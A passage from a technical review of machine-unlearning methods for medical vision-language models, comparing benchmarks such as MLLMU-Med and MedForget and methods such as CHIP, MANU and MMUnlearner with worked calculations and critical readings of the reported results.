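Xu and colleagues tested all of these objectives except NPO on their benchmark, MLLMU-Med. Its privacy part uses English questions from SLAKE, a public collection of questions about medical images. The samples are 47% CT scans, 30% X-rays and 23% MRI scans. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Med with LoRA for three passes over the forget and retain sets. After unlearning, they scored answers to open questions with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order, and answers to yes-or-no questions by accuracy.

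| Model | Forget set, ROUGE | Retain set, ROUGE | Test set, ROUGE | Forget set, yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuned model | 71.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 87.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.6 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 87.0% |
| Gradient difference | 44.3 | 76.9 | 72.8 | 75.6% |
| KL minimisation | 49.7 | 77.0 | 72.7 | 64.1% |
| "I don't know" tuning | 25.5 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 72.1% |
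| LLMU | 64.0 | 77.8 | 73.7 | 88.4% |

Gradient ascent barely changed the forget-set score. This is consistent with the method starting slowly on well-learned answers, and a longer run might have made the model forget more or ruined it. "I don't know" tuning lowered the score to 25.5, close to the base model's 19.4, without reducing performance on the retain and test sets. It also had the best Unlearning Efficiency Score, which combines the three ROUGE scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that this tuning effectively removed the private knowledge.

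The base model is a questionable comparison for that conclusion, because a retrained model would still reproduce the usual phrasing of the answers and might score well above 19.4 even with every name wrong. The 25.5 is also an average, so it could hide private answers that are still intact. A model that replied "I don't know" to about two thirds of the questions and answered the other third exactly as before would also score about 25, because "I don't know" shares almost no words with the reference.

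ROUGE also scores the whole answer, not just the private fields. Suppose the reference answer is "Ruth Alder has a small left pleural effusion". An unlearned model that answers "Ruth Alder has no abnormality" keeps the name but gets the finding wrong, and it scores 46. One that answers "This patient has a small left pleural effusion" removes the name and keeps the finding, which is exactly what Northfield wants, and it scores 75. Because a lower score counts as more forgetting, the first model is rated as having forgotten more. Some of the invented details appear only in the questions, so some of the scored answers contain nothing private.

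Unlearning also removed some medical knowledge, as the yes-or-no questions show. Xu and colleagues say good unlearning should not affect the answers to these questions because they involve no private content, and they describe the effect as limited. Yet KL minimisation lowered accuracy on the forget set from 87.8% to 64.1%, below the 72.3% the model still scored on the test set. Some of that drop may come from forgetting the particular answers, as intended, but a model that had never seen these patients should do about as well on them as on the test set.

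### Results on incorrect medical facts

The other part of MLLMU-Med concerns errors in the training data. Xu and colleagues took skin images and questions from the MM-Skin dataset, had GPT-4o write wrong diagnoses or outdated advice for some of them, and checked the results by hand. The forget set has 300 examples, the retain set 3,000 and the test set 1,500.

None of the methods removed the errors while preserving the model's other knowledge. Fine-tuning had raised the forget-set ROUGE from 32.1 to 48.6. Gradient ascent left it at 48.1, and "I don't know" tuning, the best method for private details, left it at 48.9. Gradient difference lowered it to 16.1 but also cut the test score from 42.1 to 15.2, far below the base model's 35.8. KL minimisation reduced the test score less, to 36.8, but also reduced the forget-set ROUGE less, to 39.7.

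Xu and colleagues attribute this result to the variety of the skin data. The training settings may also have contributed. They fine-tuned on this data with one-tenth the learning rate and for two passes instead of three. If they unlearned with the same settings, the model had less training to answer "I don't know". Whatever the settings, wrong facts are probably harder to isolate than invented phone numbers, which have no connection to dermatology, because a wrong diagnosis uses the same words and image features as a correct one.

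### Several deletion requests in a row

Patients ask for deletion at different times. To simulate this, Xu and colleagues split the private forget set into three equal groups and unlearned them one after another, each time starting from the model from the previous round and using the whole retain set.

The first round achieved little. "I don't know" tuning lowered the score on the group to be forgotten only from 70.1 to 67.6, and the best method lowered it to 60.7. On the new groups in the second and third rounds, "I don't know" tuning scored 10.2 and then 1.4. LLMU scored 64.8 in the first round, 37.3 in the second and 0 in the third. Both methods kept their retain and test scores above 72. The later rounds probably worked better because the model had already been trained to decline this kind of question, twice by the time the third began.

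The base model scored 25.2 on the third group without having been trained on it, which counts against the researchers' reading of the falling scores as complete forgetting. A model that wasn't trained on a patient's record still produces an answer, and that answer shares words such as "the", "left" or "patient" with the reference. A score near zero means that the model does something else on these questions, such as declining or printing nonsense, while it answers questions about other patients normally. Ruth's former colleague could exploit this with the photo of her X-ray. If the model discusses every other film but responds "I don't know" to hers, he learns that her record was in the training data and that someone had it deleted. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes how unlearning beyond a certain point makes the forget set more noticeable,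 and compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

Xu and colleagues scored each round only on its own group, so they cannot show whether the first patients, whose deletion hardly worked, benefited from the later rounds. But *ICU-Bench* runs 100 deletion requests in sequence, each for seven invented people with medical reports or employment contracts, and after every request it tests the people from all the earlier ones. Over these long sequences, information that had seemed forgotten came back and the damage to retained knowledge built up. Some methods reached low scores on the forget set only because the whole model had deteriorated. To detect this, the benchmark also rates the fluency of the answers from 0 to 2, and a model that prints repeated characters scores close to 0.

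### Separating image, text and their combination

All the objectives so far act on the words of the answer. *Forget-MI*, which Hardan and colleagues presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, acts on the lists of numbers that represent the inputs inside the model. Their classifier turns an X-ray into one list and the radiology report into another, then merges the two into a joint list from which it predicts the stage of oedema. An earlier method, MultiDelete, broke only the link between image and text and deliberately preserved each on its own. Hardan and colleagues object that in healthcare either can be private by itself, as with Ruth's report, which names her.

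*Forget-MI* compares the model being changed with a frozen copy of the original and adds up four terms:

$$L = -w_1 d_{\text{separate}}^{F} - w_2 d_{\text{joint}}^{F} + w_3 d_{\text{separate}}^{R} + w_4 d_{\text{joint}}^{R}$$

Each *d* is the straight-line distance between the two models' lists, either for image and text separately or for the joint list, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Training increases the distances on the forget set (F) and keeps them small on the retain set (R). As with gradient ascent, the formula does not limit how far the forgotten lists can move.

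For the forget set, the frozen copy receives a slightly altered record, with random noise in the image and random changes to letters and words. This is meant to move the model away from a small neighbourhood around Ruth's record instead of a single point. The method did worst without noise. Its F1 on the test set, which weights the four oedema stages equally, fell from 0.388 to 0.154 or lower.

Hardan and colleagues used 6,742 images with reports from 1,663 patients in MIMIC-CXR. They removed 3%, 6% or 10% of the data, always taking all of a patient's studies, and compared the result with a retrained model. Their membership test is a classifier that learns to separate training from test examples by the model's loss and is then applied to the forget set. The original model scores 1, the worst result.

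| Share removed | Model | Membership test | Test AUC | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Retrained | 0.000 | 0.626 | 0.362 |
| 3% | *Forget-MI* | 0.571 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 6% | Retrained | 0.769 | 0.702 | 0.427 |
| 6% | *Forget-MI* | 0.615 | 0.599 | 0.270 |
| 10% | Retrained | 0.190 | 0.629 | 0.382 |
| 10% | *Forget-MI* | 0.810 | 0.565 | 0.252 |

*Forget-MI* beat MultiDelete on the membership test by 0.20 on average, and four methods that ignore the difference between image and text all scored 1. *Forget-MI* took up to 5 hours, while retraining took up to 14. Its diagnostic performance on the test data matches the retrained model's only for the AUC at 3%, although Hardan and colleagues state that it matches overall. Its F1 is about a third lower throughout, which they attribute to the rarer stages of oedema.

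The retrained models' scores are also a reason to doubt the membership test. None of these models was trained on the forget set, yet their scores range from 0 to 0.769. If the test can wrongly label most of an unused group as training data, a score of 0.615 or 0.810 is weak evidence of what remains after *Forget-MI*. A developer would also need to adapt *Forget-MI* for a model like MedGemma, which has no single joint list. MedGemma mixes image and text gradually over 34 layers, so the developer would have to choose where to measure the distances.

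### Protecting shared medical knowledge

In *Hierarchical Dual-Strategy Unlearning for Biomedical and Healthcare Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the damage that forgetting does to related knowledge. They use a text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, and sort medical concepts into four levels: basic biomedical, general clinical, specialty-specific and surgical. They aim to make the model forget the surgical level.

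One of the two strategies in the title changes the direction of the updates. Let *g*_F be the gradient of the forget loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and *g*_R the same for the retain loss. Before each update the method subtracts part of their overlap:

$$g_F' = g_F - \alpha\,\frac{g_F \cdot g_R}{\lVert g_R \rVert^2}\,g_R$$

In a model with two weights, where *g*_F is (3, 4) and *g*_R is (1, 0), plain gradient ascent would move along (3, 4), and the 3 would also raise the loss on retained knowledge. With α = 1, the method moves along (0, 4), which to a first approximation leaves that loss unchanged. With α = 0.2, it moves along (2.4, 4). The researchers set α to 1 for basic concepts and lower it step by step to 0.2 for surgical ones.

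The other strategy gives more weight to tokens that matter a lot for the forgotten questions but little for the retained ones, so "resection" counts for more than "blood". The method also adds random noise to every update to make membership inference harder. It trains only LoRA matrices in the last four layers, about 0.1% of the model's weights.

The data were 4,183 exam questions from MedMCQA, including 782 on surgery. Unlearning reduced accuracy on surgery questions from 89.2% to 17.3%, while accuracy on the other subjects was 88.5%. With gradient ascent, accuracy was 26.8% on surgery and 81.4% on the other subjects. Without the four levels, accuracy on the other subjects dropped to 83.1%, so sorting into levels seems to protect them. In a second test, on mental health questions, the model got 79.4% of the anxiety questions wrong after unlearning and kept 89.1% accuracy on other conditions.

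MedMCQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would get about 25% right. A model that scores 17.3% is avoiding correct answers, which is the same kind of trace as a ROUGE score near zero. Gradient ascent's 26.8% looks more like ignorance. The comparison model, described as completely retrained, scored only 8.8%, which is hard to explain if it was simply not trained on surgery. The reported loss on surgical tokens also fell during unlearning, from 2.1 to 0.3, which means the model got better at predicting them, the opposite of what the method is supposed to do. These oddities make the headline numbers difficult to trust.

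Even if the reported numbers are correct, removing a specialty is a different task from removing a patient. Surgery has its own vocabulary and hundreds of exam questions to define it. Ruth's record consists of a name, a date and a common finding, and the name doesn't fit any of the four levels. The subtraction step doesn't need these levels, though, so Northfield could apply it with Ruth's record as the forget set and its other patients' records as the retain set.

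## Unlearning by editing chosen weights

Further training can shift every adjustable weight in Northfield's model, including weights that matter for other patients. Another approach is to find and change only the weights that connect Ruth's X-ray to her name. This works only if the connection is stored in a part of the model that a search can find, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that it is.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, for instance from the image tokens to the end of the question. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately with thousands of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and combines the results into one number, its activation.

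*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes how a model stores facts in its weights from how it transfers information from the input. The model needs both to name Ruth from her X-ray. Details of the image must reach the point where the model writes the name, and some weights must turn those details into "Alder". An edit that breaks only the transfer keeps the model from naming her but leaves the name in the weights.

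### MANU: switching off neurons

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* presents MANU, which works only if the link is stored in individual feed-forward neurons, in the vision encoder or the language model, that do little else. The paper reports that a model can stop answering questions about a person's picture and still answer the same questions in text alone. It attributes this to different neurons responding to the two kinds of input, so MANU measures every neuron with and without the image.

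MANU adds up four measures of each neuron's activations: their size, how often they are clearly above or below zero, their spread, and their root mean square. The first is

$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{|Z_{\text{image}} - Z_{\text{text}}|}{Z_{\text{image}} + Z_{\text{text}}}$$

where the two *Z*s are the neuron's average activation, ignoring sign, on questions with an image and on questions in text alone. A neuron that averages 0.8 with images and 0.2 without gets 0.6. MANU computes the total *I* of the four measures on the forget set and on the retain set, and ranks neurons by the ratio:

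$$S = \frac{I_F}{I_R}$$

It then sets the weights of the top few per cent to zero.

Three of the four measures reflect only the difference in how a neuron responds to the two kinds of input. A neuron that responds as strongly to Ruth's name with her X-ray as without it scores zero on all three, although it may be the neuron Northfield needs to remove.

The designers tested MANU on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general model, using MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people with portraits. Pruning 2% of neurons lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 49.2% to 38.4% on the people to be forgotten, but only from 46.7% to 44.9% on the retained people. Pruning 10% lowered accuracy to 34.8% on the people to be forgotten and to 34.2%, slightly worse, on the retained people. The designers call MANU a preliminary study.

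Li, Li and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results from MANU in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*. With the same model and benchmark, accuracy on image questions about the forgotten people fell only from 56.8% to 56.0%. With a smaller model and a different benchmark, it rose from 72.3% to 78.7%. The researchers ran MANU as a comparison for their own method and may not have tuned it well, but the contrast suggests that MANU's success depends heavily on its settings.

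Li and colleagues argue that scoring neurons one at a time misses how information passes from layer to layer, and that the top-scoring neurons are also used for knowledge the model should keep. Their method, MIP-Editor, searches for a chain of neurons across the layers and sets their activations to zero. It then retrains only those neurons, pushing the model's activations on forgotten examples towards a random direction and keeping those on retained examples near their original values.

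On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this reduced accuracy on image questions about the forgotten people from 39.2% to 4.8% and raised it on the retained people from 37.7% to 58.2%. The rise presumably comes from the extra training on retained questions. The 4.8% accuracy is far below what guessing would give, so the model is avoiding the right answers, as the text-only model did after unlearning surgery.

### MMUnlearner: limiting which weights can change

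MMUnlearner, from Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, works with single weights instead of whole neurons. It starts from gradient difference, but a mask decides which weights the gradient ascent may change. Let *g*_F be the gradient for one weight on the image questions to be forgotten, meaning how fast the loss changes as that weight changes, and let *g*_P be the same for everything the model should preserve. The mask *m* for that weight is

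$$m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_F^2 / g_P^2 \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a weight has a gradient of 0.3 for recognising Ruth in an image and 0.1 for the preserved knowledge, the ratio of the squared gradients is 9 and gradient ascent can change the weight. If the gradients are 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.25 and the weight stays fixed. The method therefore needs some weights that matter more for recognising Ruth in an image than for all the preserved knowledge, but they don't have to be close together.

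Huo and colleagues want to erase only the visual link, so their preserved data include text questions about the people the model should stop recognising. If Northfield did the same, its model would no longer name Ruth Alder from her X-ray but would still tell a stranger who asked what illness she had. To prevent this, the hospital would have to move those text questions into the forget set, and nobody has shown that the mask works as well after that change.

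On LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench, MMUnlearner lowered accuracy on image questions about the forgotten people from 45.8% to 31.2%, while plain gradient ascent lowered it only to 43.2%. Accuracy on image questions about the retained people barely changed, from 45.2% to 44.2%. MMUnlearner was meant to preserve accuracy on text questions about the forgotten people, but it fell from 38.4% to 34.2%.

The same experiments contradict the observation behind MANU. The MANU paper reports that gradient ascent on image questions removed knowledge from answers about images but left it in answers to text. Huo and colleagues, using the same model and benchmark, found that gradient ascent hurt the text answers more. Which answers are affected more may depend on training details, so a hospital would have to test both kinds of question.

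Huo and colleagues also edited one part of the model at a time. Accuracy on the forgotten people's images fell to 33.6% when they edited only the vision encoder, and to 30.4% with only the language model and projector. Because breaking the link at either end has a similar effect on the answers, a successful edit doesn't show where the link is. Editing the encoder alone also reduced accuracy on pictures of real people from 47.4% to 38.3%. If Northfield had kept its encoder fixed during training, as LLaVA-Med's developers did, editing it could only make the model worse at processing Ruth's X-ray.

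Lin and colleagues tested MMUnlearner separately on photographs of ten celebrities. When asked directly for a name, the unlearned model never identified the three people it was meant to forget, and it identified the other seven in 86.9% of their photographs, slightly more than before unlearning. After SLUG, which changes a single layer, the model failed to identify the three in 95.7% of cases, but it identified the other seven only 21.3% of the time. The choice of weights affects how much other knowledge the model retains.

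### CHIP: removing a direction

Wu and colleagues designed CHIP, which requires no training, for medical records. It treats a memory as a pattern across many neurons in the upper layers of the language model and in the projector. CHIP tries to remove only what distinguishes Ruth's record from its siblings, the records beside it in the hospital's hierarchy, whereas zeroing a neuron destroys everything that neuron does. A patient's siblings are the other patients at the same institution, and an imaging study's siblings are the same patient's other studies.

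**Step 1: collect activations.** CHIP runs each forget and retain example through the model, with image, question and answer together, and records the activations. In each language layer it averages the image tokens and the text tokens separately and then combines the two averages:

$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{image}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{text}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

The separate averages keep the image from outweighing the text. With MedGemma's 256 image tokens and 20 text tokens, a single average over all tokens would give the image 93% of the weight instead of 30%. In the projector, CHIP averages over all the image patches.

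**Step 2: select neurons.** For each neuron *i*, CHIP subtracts the average size of its activation on the retain set from that on the forget set:

$$s_i = \overline{|a_i|}_F - \overline{|a_i|}_R$$

It keeps the 5% to 7% of neurons with the highest scores.

**Step 3: find the direction.** For these neurons, let μ be the list of average activations on a set of records. CHIP subtracts the siblings' list from Ruth's and scales the result to length 1:

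$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{Ruth}} - \mu_{\text{siblings}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{Ruth}} - \mu_{\text{siblings}} \rVert}$$

To delete a whole patient or institution, CHIP computes one such direction for every record under it. It then uses singular value decomposition to summarise these directions with a smaller set, keeping enough to cover 95% of the variation. The directions it keeps become the columns of a matrix *Q*.

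**Step 4: project the direction out.** Let *W* hold the selected neurons' weights, one row per neuron, and let *I* be the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. CHIP replaces *W* once:

$$W \leftarrow (I - QQ^{\top})\,W$$

A case with two neurons can be worked by hand. Suppose their average activations are (7, 1) on Ruth's record and (3, 4) on other patients' records. The difference is (4, −3), which has length 5, so *d* is (0.8, −0.6). With a single direction, *Q* is just *d*, and

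$$I - QQ^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1 - 0.36 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the weights from one input to the two neurons are 2 and 1, the new weights are 0.36 × 2 + 0.48 × 1 = 1.2 and 0.48 × 2 + 0.64 × 1 = 1.6. The component along *d* was 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 for the old weights and is 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0 for the new ones.

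In a layer that only multiplies its input by its weights, the outputs change in the same way as the weights. At these two neurons, Ruth's average output changes from (7, 1) to (3, 4), which matches the other patients' unchanged average.

Without the sibling subtraction, CHIP would remove the direction of (7, 1) itself. Ruth's activations would become (0, 0), but the other patients' would change from (3, 4) to (−0.5, 3.5).

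With these numbers, the edit leaves the shared pattern intact because that pattern is at right angles to *d*. If Ruth's average were (7, 4) and the others' were (3, 1), *d* would be (0.8, 0.6). The edit would then change the others' average to (0.6, −0.8), which is less than a third as long. Subtracting the siblings' average therefore doesn't guarantee that shared knowledge survives.

A record may also have no siblings, as when a patient's only study must be unlearned. CHIP then uses the record's own average as the direction. Wu and colleagues argue that this is safe because there are no neighbouring records to harm. But that average also contains whatever the record shares with every other chest X-ray, and in their own tests, omitting sibling subtraction badly damaged retained knowledge.

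### The MedForget benchmark

Wu and colleagues compared CHIP with other methods on MedForget, the benchmark they published in December 2025 and later revised. From MIMIC-CXR, they kept patients with at least four imaging studies whose reports had at least three standard sections, such as Findings and Impression. The benchmark has 64 patients in eight synthetic institutions of 4 to 12 patients each. These patients have 512 studies with two X-ray views each, and each image has 20 questions, for a total of 20,480 questions.

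DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, wrote the questions and answers from the real reports. Each image has 20 questions, of which four are multiple-choice, four are fill-in-the-blank and twelve are open-ended. Eight of the open-ended questions ask which institution, patient or study the image belongs to, and the other four ask about the report.

The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Lingshu-7B on the full dataset, then tried to remove a quarter of the data from the model at one of four levels. Deleting an institution also means deleting its patients, and deleting a patient means deleting all their studies. Deleting one section of a report should leave the other sections intact.

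Free answers receive a generation score:

$$G = 0.75 \times \text{factuality} + 0.25 \times \text{ROUGE-L}$$

For factuality, GPT-4o compares the answer with the reference and rates it from 1 to 10, which the researchers convert to a percentage. After CHIP removed two institutions' data, for example, factuality on that data was 35.6 and ROUGE-L was 47.7, so the generation score was (0.75 × 35.6) + (0.25 × 47.7) = 38.6.

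This improves on ROUGE alone because a wrong finding in familiar wording should get a low rating. It is less suited to names, because GPT-4o's instructions are about "key medical information" and allow partial credit, while many of the questions ask who the patient is. The score also averages names and findings, so it doesn't measure how often the name "Andrew Lewis" survived unlearning. DeepSeek-V3's ratings correlated almost perfectly with GPT-4o's, but that agreement doesn't fix either problem.

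### How the methods compare

The table gives generation scores for Lingshu-7B, with the forget set first and the retain set second. A good method would score low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

| Method | Section | Study | Patient | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.7 / 99.3 | 97.6 / 98.1 | 99.2 / 99.4 | 98.1 / 98.3 |
| MANU | 55.1 / 56.1 | 41.0 / 45.4 | 42.9 / 52.2 | 43.0 / 48.8 |
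| Gradient difference | 55.3 / 58.8 | 41.8 / 50.4 | 42.7 / 52.3 | 42.2 / 53.8 |
| KL minimisation | 54.0 / 56.2 | 45.5 / 47.4 | 47.3 / 48.3 | 43.4 / 47.7 |
| NPO | 55.7 / 57.1 | 44.6 / 46.2 | 45.3 / 49.8 | 44.7 / 47.5 |
| CHIP | 51.8 / 60.1 | 39.6 / 49.8 | 41.7 / 53.3 | 38.6 / 53.2 |

CHIP has the lowest forget score and the widest gap between the two scores at every level. The gap is 8.3 points for sections, 10.2 for studies, 11.6 for patients and 14.6 for institutions. Gradient difference comes closest, with gaps of 3.5, 8.6, 9.6 and 11.6 points, although it doesn't locate specific weights or neurons. MANU, which locates neurons, does worse than gradient difference at every level.

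The most important numbers in the table are the retain scores, which were above 98 before unlearning and which every method cut to roughly half. This was partly deliberate, because Wu and colleagues tuned all the methods to a retain score of roughly 45 to 60 so that they could compare forgetting at a similar level of damage. Within that range, they chose the settings with the widest gap.

The comparison is therefore fair, but it ranks models that no hospital would want to use. CHIP lowered the score on the deleted institutions by 59.5 points and the score on the institutions it was meant to protect by 45.1 points. A retrained model scored 19.1 on the deleted institutions and 97.6 on the others. The results also don't show how much each method could make a model forget while keeping its retain score at, say, 90.

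CHIP's lead over gradient difference is small enough to need caution. The researchers averaged three evaluation runs, which doesn't capture how much the result would vary if they repeated the fine-tuning and unlearning. In a separate check of CHIP's settings, the institution-level gap with the same share of neurons was 12.2 points instead of 14.6, and that 2.4-point change is nearly as large as CHIP's lead.

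However, the ranking held on a second model, MedGemma-4B. From section to institution, the gaps were 6.7, 7.0, 14.4 and 11.9 points for CHIP, and 1.2, 4.7, 12.0 and 10.1 points for gradient difference.

Sections are the hardest to separate from the rest of the data because a report's Impression often summarises its Findings. A model that must forget one and keep the other still has much of the content. The levels in the table also have different forget sets, so the researchers ran another experiment where they kept the forgotten sections the same and varied only the number of identifiers in the deletion request.

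With no identifiers, CHIP's forget and retain scores were 46.8 and 55.2. Including the study, patient and institution lowered them to 38.6 and 53.2. More context seems to help forgetting, with some loss of performance on the retained data. But the second pair of scores is identical to CHIP's result in the main comparison, which should have used a different forget set, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

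### What matters in CHIP

Wu and colleagues removed parts of CHIP one at a time and kept the other settings fixed. These are the generation scores at the institution level.

| Version of CHIP | Forget set | Retain set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 38.6 | 53.2 | 14.6 |
| Without subtracting siblings | 16.1 | 21.4 | 5.3 |
| Projector left unedited | 34.8 | 46.5 | 11.7 |
| Image and text tokens averaged together | 20.8 | 27.3 | 6.5 |
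| Both of the last two changes | 22.4 | 28.7 | 6.3 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 25.7 | 24.1 | −1.6 |

Sibling subtraction matters most for protecting other records. Without it, the retain score fell from 53.2 to 21.4. The model had lost most of what it knew about everyone, which is the only reason its forget score of 16.1 looks excellent. The researchers had tuned the settings for the complete method, so each version might have done better with its own.

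Setting the selected neurons to zero gave a negative gap at all four levels, so the model did worse on the records it should have kept. This is good evidence that the neurons most active on the forgotten records also matter for other patients' records. It doesn't directly test MANU, which chooses neurons differently and had a positive gap.

Wu and colleagues edit the projector because an unedited one might keep passing the forgotten image features to the language model. Leaving it unedited narrowed the gap from 14.6 to 11.7, but it also lowered the forget score from 38.6 to 34.8, which means more forgetting. Editing the projector therefore seems to help by protecting retained records, which is hard to explain because leaving weights unedited should keep a model closer to the original. When the researchers averaged image and text tokens together, editing the projector made almost no difference,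 with gaps of 6.5 and 6.3. The table only weakly supports the idea that the projector holds part of the image-to-patient link.

### Do the edits reach the right weights?

Nobody can check this in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which weights hold a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built text-only models in which those weights are known. They trained the open 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the personal details of synthetic people in six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups.

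An AUC measured whether each method had changed the forgotten groups' weights more than other weights, with 0.5 meaning chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, all the ordinary methods scored close to 0.5. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose components before editing them, did no better than SimNPO, an NPO variant that doesn't choose components and scored 0.515. SimNPO still made the model forget well by the usual output measures, so a method can do well on those measures without editing the right weights.

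Boglioni and colleagues also tested gradient difference restricted to the correct weights. This version reached an AUC of 0.915, removed the target information at least as well as SimNPO and preserved more of the information meant to be kept. Precise editing can therefore work with a very simple objective if someone already knows which weights to edit.

The test is limited evidence about medical models because it used no images and did not include MANU, MMUnlearner or CHIP. It also scattered its target at random, which makes the target unusually hard to find for methods that choose whole components, although measuring precision only inside those components did not improve their scores. Memorized data in a real model might be more concentrated, or might spread over all of it. Boglioni and colleagues accept that locating memorized data may not always be realistic, and suggest that developers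 confine sensitive data to known parts of the model during training.

### Methods that leave the weights alone

Some methods avoid the search by intervening only while the model answers. *MLLMEraser* (2025) uses activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations to push it away from certain answers. It applies the push selectively, depending on the input.

Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models*, change the image tokens instead. A small classifier first checks whether the image belongs to someone who has asked for deletion. If so, the system selects the image tokens that receive the least attention from the question, and a second small network alters them. The researchers train that network to make the model refuse private questions and answer the rest. They tested the method on synthetic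 faces with invented biographies. The deletion requests covered only health or criminal records, so the model had to keep answering other questions about the same picture.

These systems can limit what a stranger with a login sees, but the researcher at the partner clinic has the weights and can run the model without the additions. The classifier examines only the image, so a text question about Ruth would not trigger it. It also works only if it recognises her X-ray, so Northfield would have to keep a component trained to identify the patients who asked for deletion.

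Lin and colleagues also put MANU in this group, but MANU permanently sets weights to zero, so any copy of the pruned model includes that change.

Steering also has a problem when many people ask for deletion. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) points out that as the forget set grows, its average activation approaches the average over everyone, so the steering direction no longer singles out the people to be forgotten. The paper also objects that steering is temporary and leaves the knowledge in place. It therefore uses steering during training, adding a forgotten person's average activation to the activations of retained examples and updating the weights to make the model robust to the addition.

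## How deletion is checked

Suppose Northfield has run one of these methods on its model and wants to know whether it worked. The obvious check is to ask the model about Ruth again and score the answers. A low score shows that the model no longer gives the recorded answers to those questions, but the model may have lost the information, learned to withhold it, or become worse at answering questions in general. It is also unclear how low the score should be, because a model trained without Ruth's record would still get some of the answers right.

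### Comparison with a retrained model

A retrained model provides the missing target. Wu and colleagues trained one for MedForget's institution level, where the model has to forget two of the eight invented hospitals. The table gives the forget-set score first and the retain-set score second.

| Model | Free answers | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.7 / 99.8 | 99.6 / 99.8 |
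| CHIP | 38.6 / 53.2 | 76.9 / 80.2 | 98.2 / 100.0 |
| Retrained | 19.1 / 97.6 | 53.4 / 99.5 | 68.6 / 99.7 |

Complete deletion would lower the free-answer score on the forgotten hospitals by 79.0 points, from 98.1 to 19.1. CHIP lowered it by 59.5 points, or 75% of that drop. It achieved 48% of the drop expected from complete deletion on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple choice. A hospital that tested only free answers would therefore think the deletion was mostly done, even though a multiple-choice test would show almost no effect.

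Part of the difference in scores comes from the format. A model can pick the right option from a list if it gives that option only a slightly higher probability than the others, but writing the answer out requires much more. The formats also differ in content, since most of the free-answer questions are about the institution, patient or study, whereas the other two formats cover only the report. The scores are therefore also consistent with a model that has lost many of the names but kept most of what was in the reports.

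Wu and colleagues accept that someone with a short list of plausible answers can often still find the right one, but argue that lowering multiple-choice accuracy too far would make the model clinically unusable. The retrained model is evidence against this, since its accuracy was 68.6% on the forgotten hospitals but 99.7% on the other hospitals and 92.4% on unrelated medical questions, close to the fine-tuned model's 93.1%.

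Even the 75% overstates CHIP's success, because its free-answer score also fell by 45.1 points on the hospitals it was meant to preserve. If general damage lowered the score on the forgotten hospitals by the same amount, only 14.4 of the 59.5 points lost there were selective forgetting. The same subtraction gives 78.3 points for the retrained model, so CHIP achieved about 18% of the selective forgetting that retraining did. On each of the other two formats, it achieved about 5%. This correction is rough, since the damage may differ between the two sets of hospitals. For Ruth, information destroyed by general damage is still gone, but Northfield could get that result from any method that ruins the model.

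The right target also varies with the data. On MLLMU-Med, a model can get a high ROUGE score just by matching the phrasing of the answers. MedForget's retrained model scored 9.0 on the forgotten hospitals, where many answers are just a name or an identifier. A forget-set ROUGE of 40 might mean too much forgetting on MLLMU-Med and far too little on MedForget.

Comparing the weights of the unlearned model with those of the retrained one would not help, because training involves randomness. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) add in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. Comparing the full range of outputs from repeated runs would account for the randomness, but it would require retraining and unlearning many models.

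Wu and colleagues report only one retrained model, for one level of the hierarchy, so there is none to compare with for patients, studies or report sections. A hospital would mainly use the comparison to test a method beforehand on other records, and would then have to assume that the result carries over to Ruth's.

### The Unlearning Efficiency Score

Xu and colleagues report no retrained model for MLLMU-Med. They combine the scores on the three data sets into one number instead:

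$$\text{UES} = R_R + R_T - R_F - P_R - P_T - P_F$$

*R*_R, *R*_T and *R*_F are the unlearned model's ROUGE scores on the retain, test and forget sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalties *P*_R and *P*_T are how far the retain and test scores have fallen since fine-tuning, and the penalty *P*_F is how far the forget score has risen. A penalty is zero if the score moved in the desired direction.

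The formula can be applied to a fine-tuned model before any unlearning. The model hasn't changed, so all the penalties are zero, and the score on the private data is 0.772 + 0.731 − 0.711, or about 0.79. Xu and colleagues don't report this baseline. The next table compares it with their published scores.

| Model | Private details | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning (calculated) | 0.79 | 0.52 |
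| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Gradient difference | 1.05 | −0.29 |
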